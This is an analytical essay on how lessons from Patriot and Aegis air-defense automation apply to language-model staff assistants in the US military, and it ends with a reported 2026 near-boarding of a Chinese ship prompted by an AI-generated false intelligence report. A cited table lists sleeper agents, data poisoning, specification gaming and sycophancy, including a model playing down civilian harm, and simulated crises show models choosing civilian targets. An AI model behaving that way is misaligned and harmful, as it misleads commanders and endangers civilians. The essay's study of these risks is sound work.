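# Failures of language-model decision support that air-defense automation research did not anticipate

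## Air-defense automation research and the arrival of language-model staff assistants

Military decision support means using computers to help commanders and weapon operators work out what is happening and decide what to do. Air defense is one of its longest-studied cases. A radar detects objects in the sky, and a computer labels each one as friendly, hostile or unknown. The computer may also propose a missile launch or carry one out. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying the crews who operate these systems, and their findings on trust, alarms and monitoring became a common starting point for studying how soldiers behave with automated aids.

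Since 2023, armed forces have been adding a different kind of aid, the language-model staff assistant. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in response to a written request, and military staffs now use such programs to summarize intelligence, draft plans and answer commanders' questions. The older aid put a symbol on a radar screen, while a staff assistant writes sentences and gives reasons. Some of the lessons from air-defense research still apply. Others depended on features of the radar aid that a language model lacks, and in those cases the researchers had no reason to look for the failures that now occur.

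### Supervisory control

Air defense began as manual work. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes gun crews who found aircraft by eye and ear and tried to fill the sky in front of them with shells. With missiles, which cost too much to fire in quantity, the task became choosing the right unit to fire one or two at each threat, and computers gradually took over parts of that choice. The US Army's Missile Minder system recommended which battery should engage which target. Patriot, which the Army fielded in January 1984, built the engagement logic into the weapon itself.

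Picture an operator at a Patriot console, or at a console of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne equivalent. The screen shows tracks. A track is one detected object, with its position, its speed and an identity label that the computer has worked out from the object's behavior and from whatever reply it gives to an electronic challenge. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until the operator authorizes a launch. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In both modes the machine has already done the finding and most of the classifying. The operator monitors an automated process and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand, and this is what engineers mean by supervisory control. (They also rank such divisions of labor on scales of levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one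 that ignores the operator.)

Supervising an automated air-defense system looks easier than controlling it manually, and moment to moment it usually is. But according to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory whose involvement with Patriot dates to the late 1970s, and his colleagues, operators lose situation awareness, their running grasp of what is out there, what it means and where it will be in a few minutes. Their skills also decay because they seldom practice the work they must suddenly take over. In 2004, a general asked Hawley how to get vigilance at the right time out of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After three decades with the system, Hawley concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon may be unreasonable to ask of people at all.

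### Right advice, wrong advice, and what people do with it

A track-labeling aid can miss a threat or raise a false alarm. Engineers measure these errors separately, using the hit rate (the share of real threats that the aid flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects that it flags).

Threats are rare, and this makes even a small false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose that 1,010 tracks cross a screen in a week and 10 of them are hostile, and that the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the hostile tracks and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. That makes 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. An operator who took every alert for an attack would be wrong about five times in six. The designer can demand stronger evidence before the aid sounds an alert, which brings down the false alarms and loses some hits as well, or accept weaker evidence and get the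 reverse. (Likelihood alarms, which come in several grades, try to soften the trade.)

What the operator does with the advice is a separate matter from how good the advice is. Setting one against the other gives four cases:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

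When an aid raises no alert, its silence is in effect advice that nothing needs attention, and an operator who takes no action has followed that advice.

Automation bias is the habit of following an automated aid instead of checking, so the aid's errors become the user's. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the aid raises no alert for an incoming hostile aircraft, and the operator, who has stopped scanning the screen, fails to act. In a commission error, the aid labels an airliner hostile and the operator acts on the label, even though the altitude and speed shown beside it fit an airliner.

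Over-reliance and automation bias overlap but are not the same. Someone who checks carefully and still accepts a wrong label has over-relied on the aid without automation bias, a distinction that matters when the aid can argue for its answer. A single instance of over-reliance does not prove poor judgment. If an aid is right 95 times in 100 and the operator has no other information, following it every time is the best policy, yet it still produces five cases of over-reliance in every hundred. To judge whether people rely on an aid sensibly, an experimenter has to measure both how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

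### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, and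 the interceptor shot it down. Hawley concluded that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, that the training had been too short and too heavy on rote drills, and that in the hands of an undertrained crew an automated weapon is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules may require about human control.

In the second case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight. He is not a neutral party, since he had warned the Army against automatic mode, without success, in a paper he first drafted in 1992, and he calls his account a mostly personal story. Eleven engagements are also far too few to estimate Patriot's error rate. But his explanation has support that the reprimand lacks, because similar incidents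 kept occurring with other crews in operational tests of later Patriot software, especially when the test departed from its script.

Hawley also describes the opposite error. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire on their own judgment, even in self-defense. They could fire only with specific authorization, which crews often cannot get before a ballistic missile arrives. He concludes that the order took Patriot out of the fight. In the terms of the table, an organization that had over-relied on its aid for a decade began to under-rely on it after a single decision.

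### What researchers could take for granted about the aid

All this work concerned a particular kind of machine, and researchers knew its features so well that they rarely had reason to state them. Five of these features matter for the comparison with language models.

The aid had few possible outputs. It classified an object as an aircraft or a missile, and as friendly, hostile or unknown, then recommended firing or holding fire. With so few outputs, an engineer can run many known cases through the software and count the mistakes to get a hit rate. Laboratory researchers can also program a simulated aid to be right on, say, 80 trials in 100, and watch whether people's reliance settles near that figure. Measured rates have limits, as became clear in 2003. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic brittle, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and the crews believed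 it was much more dependable than it was. Still, people could define the errors beforehand and count them afterwards.

The software also gave the same output whenever it received the same input, so an investigator could replay the recorded radar data, reproduce a wrong label, and trace its cause. Crews also benefited from this consistency. Hawley's first requirement for using such a system prudently is that crews learn through experience when to trust it and when to look harder, which they can do only if it keeps behaving as it did before.

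The operator's opinion had no effect on the label the aid gave a track. A lieutenant who expected an attack and one who expected a quiet night would see the same symbol. Because operator and machine reached their results separately, their agreement was some evidence that the label was correct.

The aid also offered little argument. It displayed a symbol, a few numbers, and perhaps a recommendation, so if operators trusted it too much, that trust had to come from elsewhere. Hawley attributes it to the Army, citing Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the complacency that followed, and a command climate in which crews were supposed to trust the system without question.

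Finally, the operator could check the label against data on the same screen. If a track was labeled a diving attacker, the operator could see whether it was losing altitude. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. Operators can still misread the data. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, believing it was descending toward them when the ship's own recorded data showed it climbing. But the crew had the correct altitude data in front of them, in a form that takes seconds to read.

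### How a language model produces text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-page intelligence summary takes several hundred such draws.

The randomness is adjustable. The model gives each candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

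$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, is a setting chosen by whoever runs the service. Suppose a draft has reached the words "the vessel is", and the candidates "hostile", "unidentified" and "friendly" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. The same question about the same vessel can therefore produce "hostile" on one run and "unidentified" on another, which is called run-to-run variability. The model computes each new word from the text so far, so the sentences that follow, including any reasons given, will tend to fit whichever word was chosen. A temperature near zero removes most of this variability, though commercial services can still return slightly different text for identical requests because of the way their hardware groups the calculations.

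The procedure does not distinguish a true continuation from a merely likely one. The models are useful because training on enormous quantities of text makes many true statements likely. When the model has no fact to draw on, the same calculation can still produce a correct-looking date, unit designation or source. False content that a model presents as fact is a fabrication, which many writers call hallucination.

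The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any attached reports. The wording of a question is therefore part of the model's input, as radar returns are part of Patriot's, and a staff officer who rephrases the question changes that input. Prompt sensitivity is the change in the answer that results from such rewording. The user's opinion also becomes part of the input when, for example, an officer writes "I think this is a feint, do you agree?"

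The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at one time. A staff with more reporting than fits must select from it, or summarize it in stages, before the model writes anything. The common solution is retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages from the staff's documents that seem closest to the question and places them in the prompt, so that the model can write from them and cite them. This helps a good deal with facts that were not in the model's training data. It can also cause errors that readers can't see in the answer, since a report that the search program misses has no influence on the text. Checking a summary is slow, because a reader has to open the source document to verify one sentence and read all the documents to find out what the summary lacks.

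A language model trained only to predict the next word continues documents, and it needs further training to answer questions. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method works well for making answers clear, polite and responsive. But raters can reward only what they notice, so they may rate a fluent, confident and agreeable answer more highly than it deserves. This is probably one cause of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer toward the view the user has expressed.

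The models of 2026 also write out long reasoning before they answer, run searches and calculations, and carry out tasks of many steps. They make fewer plain factual errors than the models of 2023, but their steps still consist of sampled text. Staffs mostly want written paragraphs rather than labels. A developer can nonetheless restore much of the older arrangement by restricting a model to a short list of labels at a temperature near zero and testing it on known cases. The model then resembles a track classifier, with measurable error rates.

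### The assistants in service

Donovan was among the earliest language-model staff assistants. Scale AI, an American company known for preparing training data, released it in 2023 so that military staff could question and summarize collections of reports. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was an early user. The Dutch defense ministry has its own assistant, DefGPT. The largest deployments are at the Pentagon, where the suppliers have changed a great deal within a year.

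Anthropic's model Claude entered classified American work in 2024. It ran inside the military's main intelligence and data systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), citing BBC reporting, says staff used it to sort satellite images and drone video, to help identify possible targets, and for research. In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national-security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

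GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, followed in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. Claude was due to join but never did. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to every lawful use. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of military systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on August 31, cleared for sensitive but unclassified material (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September the portal had had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

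Removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified systems took longer than planned, and accounts differ on the date. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier. Several people told the BBC, however, that staff still used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. The disagreement remains unresolved, since Michael had a migration deadline to defend and the BBC's sources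 are anonymous. By October 5 the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used any Anthropic product. An appeals court had upheld Anthropic's exclusion ten days earlier. The suppliers are now Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as the models that Maven's users work with.

The word "assistant" thus covers very different work. On GenAI.mil it is mostly paperwork, such as planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms. In Maven it is intelligence on which somebody may base a strike. Users may well carry habits from one to the other, since many of the same people use both kinds of tool. One official told Vincent that the official's own team had been ordered not to bring in any product without running it through AI at least once. The order required people to use AI but did not require anyone to check its output.

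Michael also reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Users can tell which model they prefer and which is faster, but neither shows which makes fewer errors on their material. Hawley concluded from Patriot that trust has to grow step by step from experience with a given system in a given situation. An analyst who had spent a year learning where Claude tended to make mistakes in summaries of drone reporting had to start again with another company's model, which was trained on different ratings and had its own weaknesses.

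## Four views of which lessons still apply

Writers on military automation disagree about how much the lessons of air defense still apply to staffs that use language models. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a critique of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another. Remedies may not transfer either, so one that worked for radar crews may not help an officer reading a language model's summary.

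Most published positions fall into four groups. Some writers hold that the lessons from air-defense automation carry over. Others hold that a staff assistant is a different kind of aid. A third group holds that language models have no place in command judgment. The Pentagon's leaders want the forces to adopt the models quickly and correct errors as they turn up. Several writers belong partly to two groups.

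### The old lessons carry over

Hawley faced the main objection to his work long before staffs had language models. His 2017 account paraphrases it as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He agrees that the technology improves but thinks it may be the easiest part to fix, while the people and organizations around it keep failing in the same ways. He writes that the Army committed all the classic "sins" of automation with Patriot, from naive trust to poor preparation of its crews. None of these failures depends on whether the machine produces symbols or text.

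He had described the underlying faults earlier, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One he calls undisciplined automation: designers automate every function they can and leave the operator to watch and override. The other is misuse by crews, who cede control to the automated system. When his team investigated the 2003 shootdowns, it was most surprised to find that the crews had behaved much as existing research on people and automation suggested they might. This is good evidence for the view, because the lessons had already transferred once, from general research on automation to a missile system.

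Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, call automation bias a "tractable" problem. They trace it to the user, the design and the organization, and they see each as a place to intervene. Their strongest example compares Patriot and Aegis, which have similar automatic functions. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy assigns several sailors to identify each track, a task they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. The difference lay in the organizations. They also look beyond weapons to the British Post Office, whose ledger entries are much closer to staff paperwork than radar tracks are. It wrongly prosecuted 736 branch operators for embezzlement because it believed a faulty accounting system over substantial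 evidence to the contrary.

Armed forces may be better placed than civilian users to apply the remedies. Drivers often learn about a car's new automated functions from the notes to a software update, with no exam to pass. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that a military can test a system, write doctrine for it, and train and discipline the people who use it. She thinks safety depends on the conditions under which a person works with a machine, and that the person's presence alone does not make the machine safe. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat automation bias as primarily a matter of human factors and training, and report that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians.

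CSET also extends this view to language models in a separate report on AI decision support for commanders. It warns that these models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It still recommends the traditional remedies of training and qualifying operators, regularly certifying units and recording incidents.

The view's weakness is that people can know a remedy and still not apply it, and Hawley's experience is the best evidence of this. After 2004 his team spent five years helping the Army act on its findings. It demonstrated a training method built on deliberate practice with expert instructors, with positive results. Units acquired the extra training equipment, but the Army did not restructure the training around the method, and it could not easily keep people in one post for the several years that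 real competence takes. If the Army could not keep crews in post long enough to master Patriot, it will find it harder to train them on an assistant whose model changes within months. The experimental support is also narrow, because the cadets judged pictures of aircraft and could compare the wings and tails with a guide, whereas an intelligence summary cannot be checked so quickly.

### The aid differs in kind

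Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that software now filters a commander's options before the commander starts to weigh them. Talbert thinks this is the main danger and that the usual diagnosis misses it.

Talbert uses "automation bias" for cases where a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the machine's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the rival targets and competing explanations, so the commander only approves the option on display. Skepticism does not help much here, because a person can be skeptical only about what is visible. Existing doctrine does not help much either, because its rules on command and delegation settle who may decide but rest on the assumption that this person can see the choices.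 Talbert recommends better-calibrated trust for automation bias, but for the triage trap he wants doctrine that requires a system, at certain decisions, to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even when that takes longer.

He writes that in the 2003 Patriot case, the people involved could see the contradicting cues but gave them too little weight. He blames the institution rather than the software, and says the problem arises when a command rewards speed and treats judgment as friction. He does not want every decision slowed down, however. Missile defense is his example of a task where machines may need to act faster than people, so he accepts a good deal of automation there.

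Talbert adds that an enemy can learn to exploit the filter. In a training exercise, an AI system watching hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system had ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognized the man by his uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration, not as proof. It also shows how such a miss can be corrected, since the footage still existed and someone had reason to review it.

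The trap is less new than Talbert makes it sound. His definition of automation bias covers following bad advice but leaves out operator omission errors. Air-defense software has also long removed information from operators' displays. Kahn and colleagues describe an Aegis function called Drop-Track, which takes a track off the user's display if it meets preset criteria for a false one, such as weather clutter. But people wrote those criteria in advance, and an engineer can run recorded tracks through them to see what disappears. When a language model reduces forty reports to one page, there is no such list of criteria to inspect. The hazard is old but has lost its main safeguard, which is a narrower claim than Talbert's and easier to defend.

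His main current example is also disputed. He cites reporting that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by Lavender, an AI targeting system, but notes that the reporting is contested and that his argument does not depend on it. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. In their reading, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, people set the filter deliberately, and the case belongs with Hawley's lessons about organizations.

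In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways share Talbert's central idea that these systems structure a decision before a person enters it. They also note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only advise. Their memo has the fullest list of ways advice from the most capable general-purpose models could go wrong. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third compares each item with air defense.

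| Failure mode | How it could appear in decision support | Nearest counterpart in air defense |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An adversary corrupts the training data, and the model learns subtly wrong behavior | None; engineers wrote the rules |
| Adversarial manipulation | An adversary feeds the system false inputs, such as spoofed sensor data | Decoys and jamming |
| Sleeper agents | A model that someone has tampered with behaves normally in tests and turns against its operators when a trigger appears | Malicious code, which an inspector can look for |
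| Specification gaming | Training rewards the wrong thing, so the model favors easily confirmed, low-value targets | None; the aid did not learn from rewards |
| Goal misgeneralization | A model rewarded for following doctrine does badly against irregular tactics | Brittleness in unusual situations |
| Sycophancy | The model plays down expected civilian harm that would complicate the mission | None |
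| Escalation | The model recommends steps that make tactical sense and widen the conflict | Slight; the aid could urge a wrong launch but planned no campaigns |
| Automation bias | Operators check less, especially when one recommendation combines many steps of analysis | The same |
| Confirmation bias | Operators accept output that fits what they already expect | Crews expecting an attack |
| Cognitive offloading | Operators hand their reasoning over to the system | Crews ceding control to Patriot |
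| Deskilling | Operators lose the ability to make the assessment themselves | The same |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed the technical failures (the first seven rows) in experiments, and they present the military consequences as plausible. The last four rows weaken the claim that the problem is distinct, because air-defense researchers already knew about all four. The new failures are concentrated in a few rows, above all specification gaming and sycophancy, in which a model can produce what looks like competent staff work but serves the wrong end.

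*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is concerned with a commander who sees several options but fails to weigh them, whereas Talbert's commander sees too few. Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wants to protect "meaningful human deliberation", the capacity to assess and compare proposed courses of action critically, with enough time and some awareness of the system's limits. Automation bias and haste already weaken this capacity. Drinkall argues that language models add "rationalization bias", because they produce fluent, coherent reasons and can make a persuasive case for whatever course they recommend. Their fluency also encourages the illusion that they reason with intentions of their own, which he calls "memetic agency". An officer under that illusion may forget that the text is sampled and may be false.

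Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which three models acted for the warring nations, and he counted the targets they chose. Llama 3.1 picked an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 picked 0.90. The difference is a reason to care which company's model a planning tool uses, at least for models of that generation. But no officer in the study made a decision after reading a model's reasons, so Drinkall's account of persuasion rests on the psychological research he cites.

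### Language models should stay out of command judgment

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), who draw on exercises at the US Army War College, accept AI in control but reject it in command. They take this distinction from Army doctrine. The science of control consists of the staff procedures, information systems and communications that help manage an operation. The art of command is the exercise of authority through judgment, experience, timely decisions and leadership.

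One of their arguments is that a language model reasons inductively, predicting from earlier observations, while command needs abductive reasoning, which they define as the ability to draw a conclusion about a problem that has no precedent. (Philosophers generally use the word more broadly, for inferring the best explanation of some evidence.) They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onward and found no meaningful pattern in them. Without a pattern, a model that relies on patterns has no basis for its predictions. It will do well while the future resembles its training data, but it may fail without warning when an enemy tries something unexpected, as enemies have good reason to do. Agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, make the problem worse. In earlier trials with the staff of US Army North, language models could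 not reliably calculate, reason about geography, or retain anything beyond their context window, and an agent would carry those faults into every step.

Their example comes from a July 2025 exercise in which Army officers training as strategists used the assistant Donovan to help draft an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' proposals left out Taiwan, and so did Donovan, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. The facilitator noticed the omission.

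The other reason is ownership. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers treat a problem as their own, because soldiers' lives depend on their work and because a person has to brief the plan and answer for it. Commanders also know their troops' morale and limits through a bond that software does not have. Officers who hand the thinking to software will end up presenting plans they do not understand.

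*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to argue that calculation misses too much of what matters, including the enemy's reaction, the will to fight, and the unreliability of information. His cautionary example is the body count, which the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and in one later survey only 2% of American commanders considered the measure effective. He would use AI to draft plans faster but leave the decision to people.

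The Taiwan episode does not support the conclusion Wilcox and Metcalf draw from it. The link between Chinese pressure on the United States and Taiwan has ample precedent and has been written about extensively, and the facilitator seems to have spotted the gap from experience with earlier classes. The assistant stayed inside the frame its users had set, which is a real fault but a different one. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The models of 2026 have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the claim that such systems are incapable of novelty by design no longer stands. This does not settle whether they can read an enemy's intentions, where nobody can check the answer in advance. The argument from ownership is stronger because it would apply to a flawless assistant too, but it is hard to apply in practice.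 A staff that picks ten reports out of two hundred for the commander to read has already done part of the judging, so control and command are harder to separate than the doctrine suggests.

### Adopt widely and correct errors in use

The Pentagon's leaders give priority to speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out this position in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. He ordered an "AI-first" force, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend.

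Hegseth's orders follow from that sentence. The department must be able to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion in buying models. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, security authorizations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven lead projects set the pace, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department has since launched Agent Network with its Pacific and Southern commands, among others, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.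 To deal with errors, Hegseth wants the department to put the tools in operators' hands, gather feedback within days, and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

He put it more briefly in remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*: "Speed wins; speed dominates." Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports the Pentagon's Emil Michael as arguing that the department has historically deployed too little AI. Outside government, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's mobilization but might overtake China by learning faster and replacing what does not work sooner. In a debate summarized in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the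 side favoring acceleration argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow.

Perhaps the best argument for rapid adoption, which Hegseth did not make in his memorandum, is that human staffs err too, so counting only the errors an assistant introduces misses those it would have prevented. Drinkall notes that supporters of AI decision aids present them as a cure for the slowness, confusion and information bottlenecks of human-led operations. They can cite the air-defense case of the Vincennes, where Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew made the mistake. Kahn points out that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer controls the aircraft better and manual corrections make a crash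 more likely. The cadets in the West Point experiment rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The most impressive figures come from the Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues report, from a 2024 study, that units such as the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With twenty people, they performed comparably to the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which needed more than 2,000. Bloomberg reported that, in the war against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

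Going from two thousand people to twenty is itself a hundredfold reduction, so the reported savings in time and staff may be the same gain described twice. Maven is also much more than a language model. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it as a platform for combining sensor data and detecting objects. The corps's results date from 2024 or earlier, when language models had barely entered classified systems, so language models probably contributed little to them. Most importantly, the figures measure speed and staffing but leave out the share of targets that proved wrong before and after Maven, which a comparison with slow human staffs would need.

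Errors can be corrected in use only if somebody notices them. A Patriot missile that hits a friendly jet leaves wreckage and prompts a board of inquiry. But a reader who doesn't know that a summary omitted the one report that mattered will be satisfied with it, so the feedback that Hegseth wants within days won't mention the omission. His orders also tie future funding mainly to measures of how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. Usage is easier to count than effect, and Gallitelli's example of body counts shows how a number can be distorted when careers depend on it. The 30-day rule also gives users less time to learn one model's faults before the next arrives.

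### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what staff assistants do and how readers respond, which people can test. One question is whether training can prepare an officer to catch a fabricated report that looks exactly like a real one, the way it teaches Patriot trainees to question a label. Another is whether a reader can notice what a summary has left out or whether, as Talbert believes, the system must be required to show it. Hawley wants crews to learn how reliable their machine is, and Hegseth wants to raise reliability round by round. Both approaches work only if a language model's reliability stays consistent across tasks and wordings.

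If no single figure exists for a model's reliability, its stated confidence in each answer might serve instead, much as a graded alarm tells an operator how likely a threat is. Talbert would hide that number until the analyst has recorded a judgment. Even people who agree that the aid is new disagree about written reasons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve a model's readable reasoning so that others can audit it, while Drinkall worries that readable reasons persuade. An assistant may also drift toward the view its commander has already expressed, in which case its agreement is weak evidence that the commander is right.

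The remaining disputes concern the division of work. A system that only writes and recommends looks like a low level of automation, which is presumably why the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. If it selects the options, however, it may belong much higher on the scale. It is also unclear whether training holds up. The cadets did well with pictures of aircraft, but a player in an Army War College game defended a flawed plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The answers affect which of the older safeguards, such as the second look before firing, crew certification and practice on hard cases, armed forces should keep for staff assistants and which they need to replace.

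## Fabricated intelligence in a convincing format

A second look before firing helps only if the person looking can see that the decision aid is wrong. Patriot and Aegis crews could at least compare a label with the altitude and speed beside it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an error in a report that readers could not have spotted from the report alone.

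### The Chinese ship

On September 18, CNN broke the story of an intelligence report, circulated across the military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst in the special operations forces gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two of four sources described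 armed personnel getting ready to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

All four sources are anonymous. The later accounts all draw on CNN, so their agreement does not independently confirm its report. Ynet reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports no immediate response from Central Command, which runs operations in the region. Nobody has named the model. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official told the network that the two are not necessarily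 very different.

CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", which could mean that the cargo was harmless or only that it was not nuclear. Without that detail, it is unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have invented a fact that was not in its material. It may have connected two unrelated true facts, such as a shipper's name and a similar name in an intercept. Or it may have misread an industrial part that has both civilian and nuclear uses, as a human analyst might. Only the first is a fabrication in the narrow sense, though press accounts treat the episode as one.

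Secondary accounts also differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command. The CNN text that Raw Story quotes word for word is the better source, and it credits officials who "dug deeper" into the analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's version would make this a case of a user catching the aid's mistake, but in CNN's version the analyst missed it and other people found it.

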